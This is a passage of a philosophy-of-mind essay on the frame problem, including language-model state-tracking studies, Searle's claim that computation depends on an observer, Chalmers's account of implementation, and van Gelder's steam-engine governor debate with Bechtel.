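His own argument has a gap at the same point. The regress threatens a system that decides what is relevant by applying explicit rules to stored sentences, but a system might store information and retrieve it another way, such as through learned associations. A system that stored nothing would still have to respond to goldenrod on one day and ignore it on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers argue connectionist networks face the frame problem too. Representations also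 differ in how much updating they need. If R1 had used a scale model of the room, pulling the model wagon would have moved the model bomb without any rule about bombs. So the argument counts against one way of using representations, and extending it to all of them would take a further argument.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, accepts much of Dreyfus's picture but asks how a physical system could work as Dreyfus describes. He divides the frame problem in two. Within a single context, he thinks, special-purpose links between an animal and its surroundings can keep out what is irrelevant. A female cricket, for example, finds a mate with an auditory system that responds only to something very like the male's song, so she never has to sort through other sounds. Wheeler allows that such links may involve representations. The harder problem is moving between contexts when there is no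 fixed list of them. For this he appeals to *continuous reciprocal causation*, in which large numbers of components constantly influence one another, so that no component has a fixed role. He thinks representational explanation then fails, because we can no longer say which part stands for what.

That may well be how brains change from one context to another, but it does not explain how they change to the right one. The parts of a thunderstorm also influence one another continuously, but a thunderstorm is not sensitive to relevance. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account, in which an animal's past experience shapes a set of *attractors*, patterns of brain activity towards which nearby patterns move. A new smell pushes the brain into one of these patterns, and the animal responds accordingly. This avoids a search through stored facts, at least for smells that resemble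 earlier ones. When a situation is really new, Dreyfus says people step back and use their general familiarity with the world to figure out what is relevant. He does not explain how they do this, which was the original question.

Defenders of representation have not fully solved the problem of relevance either. McDermott replied that people often miss consequences of their own actions, as novice chess players do, so a program that stops thinking too early is no worse off than a human being. Fodor objected that this does not settle when the program should stop. Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many specialist processes work in parallel, each checking for information relevant to its own task, and that the winners of a competition broadcast their results to all the others. This removes R2D1's single long list. But the right specialist still has to win, so much of the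 explanation has to come from whatever decides the competition.

### Relevance and non-change in language models

Large language models learn from text, and nobody gives them frame axioms or rules of relevance. Researchers have tested how they handle both forms of the frame problem.

There is little evidence on how well language models judge relevance. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that might collapse. The models had to identify which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route after a path closed. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several very small models scored close to zero. These averages come from five runs of a single prompt, and GPT-4o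 graded the answers, including its own. The task also omits the problem that worried Fodor, because it gives the model ten candidate facts, whereas someone thinking about a jockey has to think of the goldenrod unprompted.

Other work on non-change reports familiar mistakes. In the planning benchmark *SIMMER* (2026), models tried to open refrigerators that were already open and to fetch objects from places where they no longer were. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked ChatGPT through multi-step instructions and found that its errors increased mainly on facts that the current step should not have changed. ChatGPT either carried an earlier mistake forward or changed a correct entry for no reason. The number of things to track does not seem to be the cause. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding entities did not lower scores, although longer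 chains of updates did for some models. If the models were checking every stored fact after every event, as R1D1 did, one would expect adding entities to lower scores.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined the models' internal computations. They gave the models texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes, and end with a question about what one box contains. They then trained *probes*, small models that predict a property from a network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units compute for a given input. At the last word of the question, probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box held each object mentioned in the text were right less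 than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model apparently doesn't keep a running description of all the boxes, but gathers the relevant information from the earlier text once the question specifies a box. Simple probes could, however, miss a running description stored in a more complicated form.

This resembles Brooks's advice to look at the world again instead of keeping a copy of it, except that the model looks again at the text. But the text is a record of events, and the model still has to determine which facts are still true after those events. Tang and colleagues found that it handles removals by marking the object as removed, regardless of which box it was in. In the original test each object appeared only once, so this shortcut gave the right answers.

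The researchers then wrote cases in which the shortcut should fail. In some, the text put one pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, then described the removal of the one in Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of these cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. When the text described removing a hat from Box 0 although the only hat was in Box 3, the rates were 84% and 49%. The pill cases are the fairer test, because a human reader might take the instruction about the hat for a mistake. Erasing the mark from the activations often brought the missing object back, which is good evidence that the mark caused the error. Both models are at least two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the results show that a system can pass a test of what has stayed the same by a method that does not track what has changed.

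Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tried the opposite method, which is close to Shakey's. They had a language model write out the state of every object, apply the actions one at a time, write out the complete new state after each, and answer the question from the final description. They tested four types of question in each of seven domains, and GPT-4o scored higher with this method than when asked directly in 24 of the 28 comparisons. On questions about the full state of a depot with crates and trucks, its score rose from 74% to 95%. The prompts also included handwritten descriptions of what each action does, which may account for part of the gain. On the same type of question in a domain about moving around a grid, GPT-4o's score fell from 80% to 53%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did worse with this method in 15 of the 28 comparisons. Wu and Liu attribute some of the remaining errors to the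 frame problem. While rewriting the description, the model sometimes changed objects that the action had not affected.

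## Searle's wall and the claim that computation depends on an observer

The frame problem arises for machines that store symbols. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, asked what makes anything inside a machine a symbol in the first place. He answered that people do, by using or interpreting it as one. If he is right, neuroscientists could never discover that the brain is a computer.

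Searle was already known for a different argument, the Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by using a rulebook to look up which characters to send back. The answers look fluent although the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer contains symbols and asked whether they mean anything to it. His 1990 argument concerns whether the computer contains symbols at all.

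### From symbols to observers

The core of the argument has five steps:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to a program.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property. Every symbol is some physical thing, such as ink or a voltage, but physics does not say which things are symbols, or when two of them are the same symbol.
3. A thing is a symbol only because someone uses or interprets it as one.
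4. So people assign computation to a physical system. They do not discover it there.
5. So nobody could discover that the brain is, in itself, a computer.

Searle starts with Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine, which writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A real computer doesn't need written numerals, only something that can count as a 0 or a 1, and almost anything will do. Searle cites the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who suggested trained pigeons. A carburettor, by contrast, can't be made out of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Searle then compares symbols with chairs. Explorers might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only if somebody used it or thought of it as one.

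Searle thinks the claim "the brain is a digital computer" lacks a clear sense rather than being false, like the claim that the brain is a book.

The argument is weakest between the second step and the third. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, objects that Searle uses "intrinsic" in at least three senses. Calling a property intrinsic to physics can mean that the physical facts settle which things have it, that physical terms can define it, or just that it is real rather than a manner of speaking. The second step is about definition, but the conclusion depends on what is real. For example, physics has no definition of "predator", since spiders and sharks share no distinctive physical property, yet sharks were predators long before anyone existed to classify them.

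The third step therefore needs separate support, which the wall example seems to provide. If any object could be running any program, only an observer's choice could single out the program it runs.

### Four minutes in the life of a wall

Searle says that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He does not construct this pattern, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown in 1988 how to construct one for much simpler machines. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out Putnam's method, which works for a wall as well as for a rock.

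A machine with two states, A and B, switches every minute, so over four minutes it goes A, B, A, B. Someone watches a wall for the same four minutes. The wall's molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement, so it passes through four different conditions, w1 to w4. The observer then defines the wall as "in A" when it is in w1 or w3, and "in B" when it is in w2 or w4. Under this mapping, the wall has also gone through A, B, A, B. The last column of the table gives a similar mapping for a different machine.

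| Minute | Condition of the wall | Label for a machine that goes A, B, A, B | Label for a machine that goes A, A, B, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 | A | A |
| 2 | w2 | B | A |
| 3 | w3 | A | B |
| 4 | w4 | B | B |

The observer can build either mapping only after the fact. To label w3, the observer has to look up what the machine does in the third minute, and the same wall fits both machines because the label comes from the machine and not from the wall. Nobody could use the wall to find out what happens in the fifth minute. They would have to work that out themselves and then label w5 to match. (A similar result holds for neural networks, where a flexible enough mapping can match almost any algorithm to a network's activations.)

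The mapping also doesn't cover what the wall would have done on another input. Suppose the alternating machine has a button that makes it stay in its current state for one more minute. Nobody pressed the button during the four minutes, but if someone had pressed it in the second minute, the machine would have gone A, B, B, A. Suppose also that a knock on the wall counts as pressing the button. A knock would have put the molecules into conditions that never occurred, and the mapping has no labels for those conditions.

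### What Chalmers adds

Chalmers argues that a system runs a program only if each rule of the program corresponds to a dependable causal connection in the system. Matching the program's steps on one occasion is not enough. If a rule leads from state A to state B, the wall must go from a condition labelled A to one labelled B however it came to be in A, and the same must hold for rules that the actual run never used. The wall doesn't meet this requirement, because a draught could have put it in a condition with no label.

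Chalmers shows that a rock containing a clock and a dial can meet this requirement for any machine without inputs. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence dependable, and the rock's states under the dial's unused settings can stand for the machine's unused states. He concludes that machines without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

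Inputs make the task harder, because one state must lead to several others, depending on the input. The trick still works if the system keeps a record of everything it has received. It is then in a different condition after every possible series of inputs, so an observer can again give each condition whatever label the program requires. Chalmers compares a machine that answers 0 to every number with one that tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 whatever the result. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine counts as running the second one's program, although it never tests anything.

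Chalmers's final condition is that the program's separate parts must correspond to separate parts of the system. A word processor, for example, has one value for the cursor's position and others for the letters on the page, and how each value changes depends on some of the others. The system must have a different region for each value, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. Labelling the whole wall minute by minute doesn't provide any such parts. A system that doesn't really run the program could still meet the condition if each of its parts recorded the state of every other part. But a system like this with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude even this imaginary system but doesn't yet.

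Endicott reaches a similar conclusion about the wall by a different argument. In a note, Endicott reports a referee's suggestion that having the right pattern gives a system only the *capacity* to implement a program. On this view, the system implements the program only if a stored copy of it interacts causally with the device, and the wall has no stored copy. This seems too strict as a general definition, since a circuit wired for a single task, like the chip in Brooks's toy cars, stores no program either. Endicott's own point, which is closer to Chalmers's, is that implementation depends on whether the system has parts that are disposed to interact, which a snapshot of the wall can't show.

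Not everyone accepts an appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) is a rejoinder to Chalmers, who himself mentions an earlier worry of Tim Maudlin's. Cutting a connection that a brain is not using changes what the brain would have done, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the person is experiencing. That is a problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness. It matters less for deciding which program a machine is running, because a device that could not have responded to a different key was not running WordStar.

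The wall, then, does not run WordStar. Searle himself thought a stricter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between the program's states, could probably rule out such cases, but he said "the really deep problem" was that symbols depend on an observer.

### How much is left for the observer to decide

Chalmers holds that whether a system has the causal organisation a program requires does not depend on an observer, who only chooses which of several correct descriptions to use. Searle had considered and rejected the suggestion that "symbol" is just shorthand for states and the transitions between them, because he thought a physical state is a computational state only if someone gives it that role. He did allow that scientists might find events in the brain with the same pattern as a text editor. Both therefore think the pattern could be discovered, but they disagree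 about whether the pattern alone is a computation.

A single logic gate shows how much choice an observer has. In an example of Block's, 4 volts stands for 1 and 7 volts for 0, but only by convention. A gate might put out 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 7 volts means 1 | If 7 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
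| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and "or" on the second. Both readings fit what the gate would do on any input, so Chalmers's conditions don't rule out either. Searle is therefore right that an observer can choose between "and" and "or", but this is a much weaker claim than his wall example seemed to support, because the observer can't make the gate respond differently to its inputs.

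Mechanistic accounts of computation are meant to leave less to the observer's choice. Rapaport (2018) begins a survey of definitions of "computer" with Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski's question of why a slide rule is a computer and an egg beater is not. One definition in the survey, from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, is roughly that a digital computer is a mechanism whose function is to process strings of digits by a rule, where a digit is a kind of state that the rest of the mechanism responds to in a uniform way. If a gate reacts to 6.9 volts exactly as it does to 7.1, the two voltages are the same digit for that gate, regardless of how an observer interprets them. This directly answers the second step of Searle's argument, because it makes "same symbol" depend on how the device works. Neither the egg beater nor the wall has parts whose function is to process digits.

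Piccinini's digits do not need to mean anything, so his account leaves open whether the gate is adding numbers, recording votes or representing a bridge. The account also relies on functions. A laptop's functions come from its designers, and a brain's presumably come from evolution. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that functions are observer-relative too. He accepted that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone observes them, but held that pumping blood is their function only relative to an observer. Someone who agrees will not be persuaded by Piccinini's mechanistic account, but will also have to say that a diseased heart is malfunctioning only relative to an observer.

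### Do ordinary computers compute anything?

Some critics argue that on Searle's view even a laptop computes nothing. A computer has to be in one state of its program at a time, but if every labelling is equally good, a laptop is in all of the program's states at once. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that a system runs a program relative to a mapping, much as things move relative to a frame of reference. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and neither fact depends on an observer.

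Searle answers that being observer-relative does not make something arbitrary or unreal. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, points out that a ten-pound note is money only because people treat it as money, but it really is money. Similarly, not every object can serve as a knife. He would say that a laptop really computes, because people build, program and use it for that purpose. A falling stone can compute too. Someone who drops it off a cliff, times a fall of three seconds and applies the formula *s* = ½*gt*² learns that the cliff is about 44 metres high. On Searle's view, no one is computing anything when nobody times the fall, even though the stone falls in the same way.

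This answers the charge but makes the original conclusion less dramatic. If physical features make a laptop suitable for running WordStar and a wall unsuitable, scientists can look for such features in a brain. The biologist John Maynard Smith made a related point in a 1990 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, saying that a computer can simulate digestion but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate an airplane landing.

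Searle also doubts that finding a program in the brain would explain anything, because a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. His word processor simulates a typewriter, he notes, but nobody would explain a typewriter by saying that it runs word-processing software. He is right about typewriters, but a typewriter doesn't meet Chalmers's conditions, since it produces similar pages without having parts that correspond to the program's stored values. If a brain did have such parts, with the right connections between them, a scientist could use the program to predict what should happen when one of them changed. The hardware would still do all the causing, but the program could help explain the brain, just as engineers explain an engine by its pistons rather than its atoms.

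### The reader inside the head

Unlike a laptop, the brain has no user to read its symbols. The vision scientist David Marr described seeing as a process that turns the flat image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asks who reads this description. He thinks such theories tacitly rely on a *homunculus*, a little man in the head.

The usual reply, which Searle takes from Dennett, is to divide the little man's job into smaller jobs that need less intelligence. A machine might multiply six by eight by adding sixes, add by operating on binary digits, and operate on the digits with two-position switches, which need no intelligence at all. Searle objects that the switch positions count as 0s and 1s only if someone interprets them that way, so dividing the job does not remove the need for an interpreter.

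Maynard Smith suggested a case with no reader, in which a program for driving a car would examine the picture on a screen, recognise the patterns that mean a car is approaching on the wrong side of the road, and slam on the brakes. In his exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, he said that this process "would be one of translation", although it involves no words and no little man. The resulting state has its effect because the brakes respond to it, just as the rudder in Ramsey's toy car responds to the groove. If that is enough for the machine to use the state, Searle's demand for a reader is too strong.

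Searle argues that a theory of the brain can't treat symbols as economists treat money. Economists can explain a rise in the dollar by a rise in interest rates, even though both depend on people's attitudes, because the investors who have those attitudes are part of the economy. The brain contains no such people. If the people who interpret its states are scientists outside it, their interpretation plays no part in how the brain works, and if the interpreter is inside, the theory assumes the intelligence it was supposed to explain. Maynard Smith's car escapes this objection only if a state can stand for something because of what it does in the machine, without anyone to interpret it, which Searle denies.

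### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle is not a sceptic about the mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguishes three ways of talking about content. A thirsty person has a desire to drink, and the content of that desire is *intrinsic* because the desire has it whether or not anyone describes it. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty only because French speakers use it that way, so its content is real but *derived*. Someone who says that a dry lawn is thirsty attributes no desire to it. The lawn is in a situation in which a person would be thirsty, so its thirst is only *as if*. The content of maps is also derived, and talk of thermostats "perceiving" the temperature is also as if.

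Searle argues that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and "as if" intentionality will have to say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. This shows that a line must be drawn between things that have intentionality and things that don't. But a theory based on functions also excludes the stone, which has no function that it could fail to perform, and it includes many brain states that Searle would leave out.

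In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, first published in 1990, Searle argues that an unconscious state has real content only if it could in principle become conscious. When he drives in England, he keeps to the left without thinking about the rule, but he could call it to mind, and that rule guides him. Another rule, "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line", would predict the same driving in a British car, but he is not following it. When his dog Ludwig catches a tennis ball bouncing off a wall, Ludwig really is trying to catch the ball, but he is not following a rule about angles of reflection and the elasticity of tennis balls, because no dog could become aware of such a rule.

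Searle takes the same view of a reflex that keeps vision steady. When the head turns left, the eyes turn right by almost the same amount, so that the scene doesn't blur. It is as if the brain calculated the speed of the head and sent the opposite speed to the eye muscles. What actually happens, on his account, is that fluid moves in the inner ear, nerve cells fire and muscles contract, and there is no calculation that anyone could become conscious of. (McDowell's "as if" marks a different contrast, between an animal's parts and the whole animal.)

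Unlike the stone, the reflex can go wrong. When someone first puts on strong magnifying glasses, their eyes move too little to keep the enlarged scene still. Over the following days, the reflex strengthens until the movement is about right. A defender of representation can say that the signal to the eyes misrepresented how far they had to move, and that the brain corrected the error. Searle can reply that the correction is one more physical process. His argument about symbols doesn't settle this, because even if every symbol needs a user, it doesn't follow that content must be accessible to consciousness. Endicott treats the link to consciousness as a separate argument and concludes that its main premises, like those of the other arguments, still need support.

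## Van Gelder's steam-engine governor

Searle thought that the reflex that steadies the eyes involves no calculation, only fluid, nerve cells and muscles. In 1995 Tim van Gelder made a similar claim about the governor, which James Watt used to regulate his steam engines in the late eighteenth century. His paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" proposed that minds might work more like Watt's governor than like digital computers. He also denied that the governor contains a representation, even though one of its parts rises and falls with the engine's speed.

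### Two ways to steady an engine

A steam engine that drives looms should turn at a steady speed, but its speed depends on how much steam it receives and how much work it has to do. If someone connects another loom, the engine and all the looms already running slow down unless the engine gets more steam. A worker could adjust the throttle valve by hand, but Weinberger (2025) remarks in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the worker might react too slowly.

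Van Gelder imagined how a present-day programmer might automate the job:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve, then go back to step 1.

A machine built this way would need separate inner states to represent the speed, the pressure and the correction. It would work in steps, with a different part for each job. Van Gelder thought these features usually go together.

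Watt's governor has none of those steps. Watt took the idea from windmills. A vertical spindle turns at a speed proportional to the flywheel's, and two hinged arms hang from it, each ending in a metal ball. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. All of this happens continuously and at the same time.

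### The equation for the arms

Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with an equation for a pendulum on a rotating hinge:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

- θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, dθ/dt is how fast that angle is changing, and d²θ/dt² is its acceleration.
- ω is the speed of the engine, and n is a constant for the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle.
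- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and l is the length of an arm.
- r is a constant for the friction at the hinges.

The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity back towards the spindle, and the third is friction, which opposes any movement.

When the arms are at rest at a given speed, their velocity and acceleration are both zero. The friction term is then zero, so the other two terms must be equal, and dividing by sin θ gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms 0.3 m long on a spindle turning at 8 radians per second (about 1.3 turns per second), cos θ is 9.81/(0.3 × 64), or 0.51, so the arms rest at about 59°. At 10 radians per second they rest at about 71°. Below about 5.7 radians per second the formula has no solution. The spindle is turning too slowly to lift the arms, so they hang straight down.

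Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, treats such behaviour geometrically. A system's *state space* is the set of all the states it can be in, pictured as a space it moves through. While the spindle turns at a fixed speed, the state of the arms consists of their angle and the rate at which it is changing, so the state space is a plane. At 8 radians per second the point "59°, not moving" is an attractor, since nearby states move towards it. If someone pushes the arms up to 65° and lets go, they swing back past 59°, then out again, and friction gradually brings them to rest. Arms hanging straight down would also stay where they were, since sin θ is then zero, but that resting state is not an attractor, because the slightest nudge would send them outwards.

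So far the speed has been fixed, as if someone had disconnected the arms from the valve. With the valve connected, the angle of the arms changes the steam supply, the steam changes the speed, and the speed changes the attractor towards which the arms are moving. This is an example of *coupling*, in which each of two systems continuously affects how the other changes.

The governor does not keep the speed constant, although van Gelder and many textbooks say it does. Weinberger points out that it could not work if it did, because the angle of the arms both registers the speed and sets the valve. Suppose the engine is running steadily with the spindle at 10 radians per second and the arms at 71°, and someone connects another loom. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open, which means the arms must stay lower, perhaps at 69°. By the formula, they rest at 69° only if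 the spindle turns at about 9.5 radians per second, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. In Weinberger's view, the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand for work.

### Does the angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder rejected the natural intuition that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine and that the governor works because it does. He called this intuition misleading and gave four reasons against it. Bechtel answered all four in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

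Van Gelder first argued that calling something a representation should help to explain how the system works, and that the standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the missing word doesn't matter. Van Gelder's own account says that the arms rise with the speed and that their rising closes the valve, so it already treats the arms' angle as a stand-in for the speed. The flywheel's speed could not move the valve without the arms, so Watt added them to turn the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use.

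This reply proves less than Bechtel needs, because much the same is true of parts that nobody would call representations. A crankshaft turns a piston's up-and-down motion into rotation that the wheels can use, but it does not represent the piston. One difference is that the crankshaft passes on the engine's power, while the arms use a little of that power to control the rest. Another difference is that describing the arms' angle as a stand-in for speed explains what other devices could replace them. An electric speedometer wired to a motor on the valve would follow quite different equations and do the same job. Van Gelder could answer that the arms' function explains this without any mention of what they stand for.

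He also argued that even if the angle is correlated with the speed, correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and argues that a representation also needs a user, some further process that relies on the state because of the information it carries. The valve uses the angle, whereas no part of the engine uses the pitch of the engine's noise, which may also rise with its speed.

Van Gelder then denied that there is a proper correlation at all. The arms take time to move, so unless the speed and the arms have both settled, the angle lags behind the speed, and the valve responds to the angle throughout. If the spindle in the example jumped from 8 to 10 radians per second, the arms would start to accelerate outwards at once. After a twentieth of a second, though, they would have moved only about 1 of the 12 degrees to their new steady angle, so they would still be close to the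 angle for 8 radians per second.

Bechtel says that at such a moment the angle misrepresents the speed. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks, since that is how the people who rely on it use them. The behaviour of real governors supports Bechtel, since a governor works because the mismatch between angle and speed is usually small. If the arms lag too far behind, they keep closing the valve after the engine has slowed, and the speed swings up and down instead of settling, a fault engineers call hunting.

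Van Gelder considered his last reason the deepest. The angle and the speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", and he thought that standing for something was too simple a relation to describe this. Bechtel sees no conflict, since one thing can stand in for another and also help to change it. When a driver keeps to the speed limit by watching the speedometer, the needle depends on the car's speed, which depends on how the driver responds to the needle, but the needle still shows the speed. Mutual influence makes the description more complicated but gives no reason to think it is wrong.

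### How much of the dispute is about the word

Van Gelder and Bechtel agree on how the governor moves and on the equation, and they start from nearly the same definition of representation. Van Gelder, following Haugeland, took a representation to be, at its core, a state that stands in for something under a general scheme and so allows the system to behave appropriately. The arm angle fits that definition. Each spindle speed above 5.7 radians per second has its own resting angle, which is systematic enough for a scheme, and the valve behaves appropriately because of the angle. But van Gelder's version omits Haugeland's requirement that the thing represented not be reliably present. The flywheel drives the spindle whenever the engine runs, so the spindle's speed is reliably present to the arms, as the sun is to a sunflower tracking it by day. The angle is therefore not a representation under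 Haugeland's full list of conditions.

Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, thinks that Bechtel's standard misses what psychologists originally wanted from representations. They needed to explain how an animal can act sensibly when its senses give it too little information, and they proposed that it uses an internal model. Keijzer describes a toy robot, built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, that moves around on a table but has no sensor for the edge. As it travels, its main wheels drive two small wheels that move a piece of sandpaper underneath it. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table and a ridge around its border. When a small wheel meets the ridge, it closes a circuit and rings an alarm before the robot falls off.

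The position of the small wheels on the sandpaper stands for the position of the robot on the table, and the ridge stands for an edge that the robot cannot detect. Nothing in the governor works like that, because its arms only respond to the engine's current speed. For Keijzer, a state that varies with something outside it is a representation only if it belongs to a model of this kind, and he would rather give states that don't another name.

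Whether the angle of the arms counts as a representation therefore depends mostly on which definition we choose. Bechtel's standard is so easy to meet that he finds information-carrying parts in fermentation, where the amount of a molecule called ADP indicates whether a cell needs more energy. If yeast meets the standard, showing that a brain meets it tells us very little about thinking. Bechtel himself says the governor is not a very interesting case, and he suspects van Gelder's real target was higher-level representations, such as concepts.

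Weinberger's correction raises a further difficulty that neither of them discusses. When the engine is running steadily, the load determines how much steam it needs and therefore the angle, so the angle is as good a guide to the load as to the speed. Bechtel would presumably say that it represents speed, because Watt meant the valve to respond to speed. But if the useful effect of the governor is to match steam to load, the angle could equally well represent load, and the mechanism alone gives no reason to prefer either reading.

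### The dynamical hypothesis

Van Gelder offered the governor as a model for the hypothesis that people and other animals are, in their cognition, dynamical systems. He did not claim that the governor itself thinks. In 1998 he set out the hypothesis at length, dividing it into a claim about what thinking creatures are and a claim about how scientists should study them. He counted a system as dynamical if distances between its states, or in time, systematically affect what it does. In the governor, the distance between arm angles of 59° and 71° affects how far the valve opens. In an ordinary digital computer, by contrast, the symbol A differs from B and from Z, but is no nearer to one than the other in any way that affects the program.

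One of his examples concerns people who wag both index fingers in rhythm. At low speeds they can do this in two stable ways: *in phase*, with the fingers moving as mirror images, or in *antiphase*, with both swinging to the same side like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the antiphase pattern breaks down and the fingers slip into phase. The physicists Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz and the psychologist Scott Kelso described this in 1985 with an equation for a single quantity φ, the difference between the positions of the two fingers in their cycles:

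dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive numbers, and b shrinks relative to a as the movement gets faster. In-phase movement (φ = 0) is always an attractor. Antiphase movement (φ = 180°) is an attractor only while 4b is greater than a. Once the movement is fast enough that 4b is less than a, the slightest disturbance moves φ from 180° towards 0. The equation also explains why people who slow down again tend to stay in phase, since in-phase movement is stable at every speed.

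No stored instruction determines when the fingers switch, and it is hard to see what φ would represent. The finger example is better evidence for van Gelder than the governor is, because it concerns people. But coordinating two fingers is very different from planning a holiday, and critics made the same objection to most of the early cases.

A system can also be dynamical in van Gelder's sense and full of representations. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, complains that the governor has had too much influence on intuitions. He proposes instead the MONIAC, a computer built by the economist Bill Phillips in 1949, in which water flowed between tanks to show how money moves through an economy. The water levels change continuously and affect one another, as the governor's parts do, yet they plainly stand for sums of money. Searle would point out that they stand for money to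 the economists who read them, but the example still shows that continuous mutual influence does not exclude representation.

Van Gelder accepted this. He and Robert Port had already written in 1995 that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation". In 1998 he listed things that could serve as representations, including attractors, paths through state space and the settings that shape them, and described the researchers who do without representation altogether as a small but influential group. The difference, he insisted, was that the laws of a dynamical system apply to its numerical states whether or not those states represent anything. The dynamical hypothesis therefore does not depend on his argument about the governor. Zednik (2011) adds that some dynamical explanations describe the parts of a mechanism and what they do, so scientists can still ask whether any of those parts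 represent anything.

### Beer's evolved agents

Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, tested the approach on simulated animals whose nervous systems he could examine completely. In the early 1990s he and John Gallagher produced controllers for a six-legged walking insect, with a network of five simulated neurons for each leg. They evolved the circuits instead of designing them. A program started with random networks, kept those that carried the insect furthest, varied them slightly and repeated the process over many generations.

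Some of these networks received a signal from a sensor that measured the leg's angle. When Beer held that signal fixed, the network's activity settled at an attractor and stayed there, so the network produced no steps by itself. In a walking insect, the network moved the leg, which changed the signal, and the attractor kept shifting before the activity could reach it. This coupling of network and body produced the rhythm. Other networks evolved without a sensor and generated the rhythm alone.

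The sensor signal could count as a representation of the leg's position by Bechtel's standard, but the walking can be explained without calling the signal a representation. Like the governor, the insect only has to respond to what is happening now.

Beer's later agents had to take past events into account. In a 2007 study, he and two colleagues evolved agents that smelled one of two odours and then had to open or close their mouths, depending on whether edible food would follow. The pairing of smells and food occasionally reversed, and the agent had to learn the new one. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The researchers held each smell constant to find the attractors, then recorded the neural activity at the end of every smell and every reward or punishment. The recorded states fell into separate clusters, and treating each cluster as a single state gave a small state machine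 with two cycles, one for each pairing. An unexpected result moved the agent from one cycle to the other.

This small machine is the kind of thing van Gelder contrasted with the governor, and the researchers found it by dynamical analysis. The clusters recur from trial to trial and different signals reliably move the agent between them, so the machine is not an arbitrary labelling like that of Searle's wall. The cluster an agent is in also depends on which smell currently goes with food. The governor cannot keep track of its past like this, because after any disturbance it drifts back towards the one resting state that fits the current load.

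In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams analysed agents that watched one object fall and then had to catch or avoid a second one, depending on which was bigger. Dynamical analysis showed how the agents decided. Early in the second object's fall, all the possible paths through the agent's state space led towards one attractor. Later there were two, and the sizes of the objects determined which one the agent headed towards. The researchers also used information theory to measure how much each neuron's activity revealed about each object's size at each moment. They regarded the two analyses as complementary.

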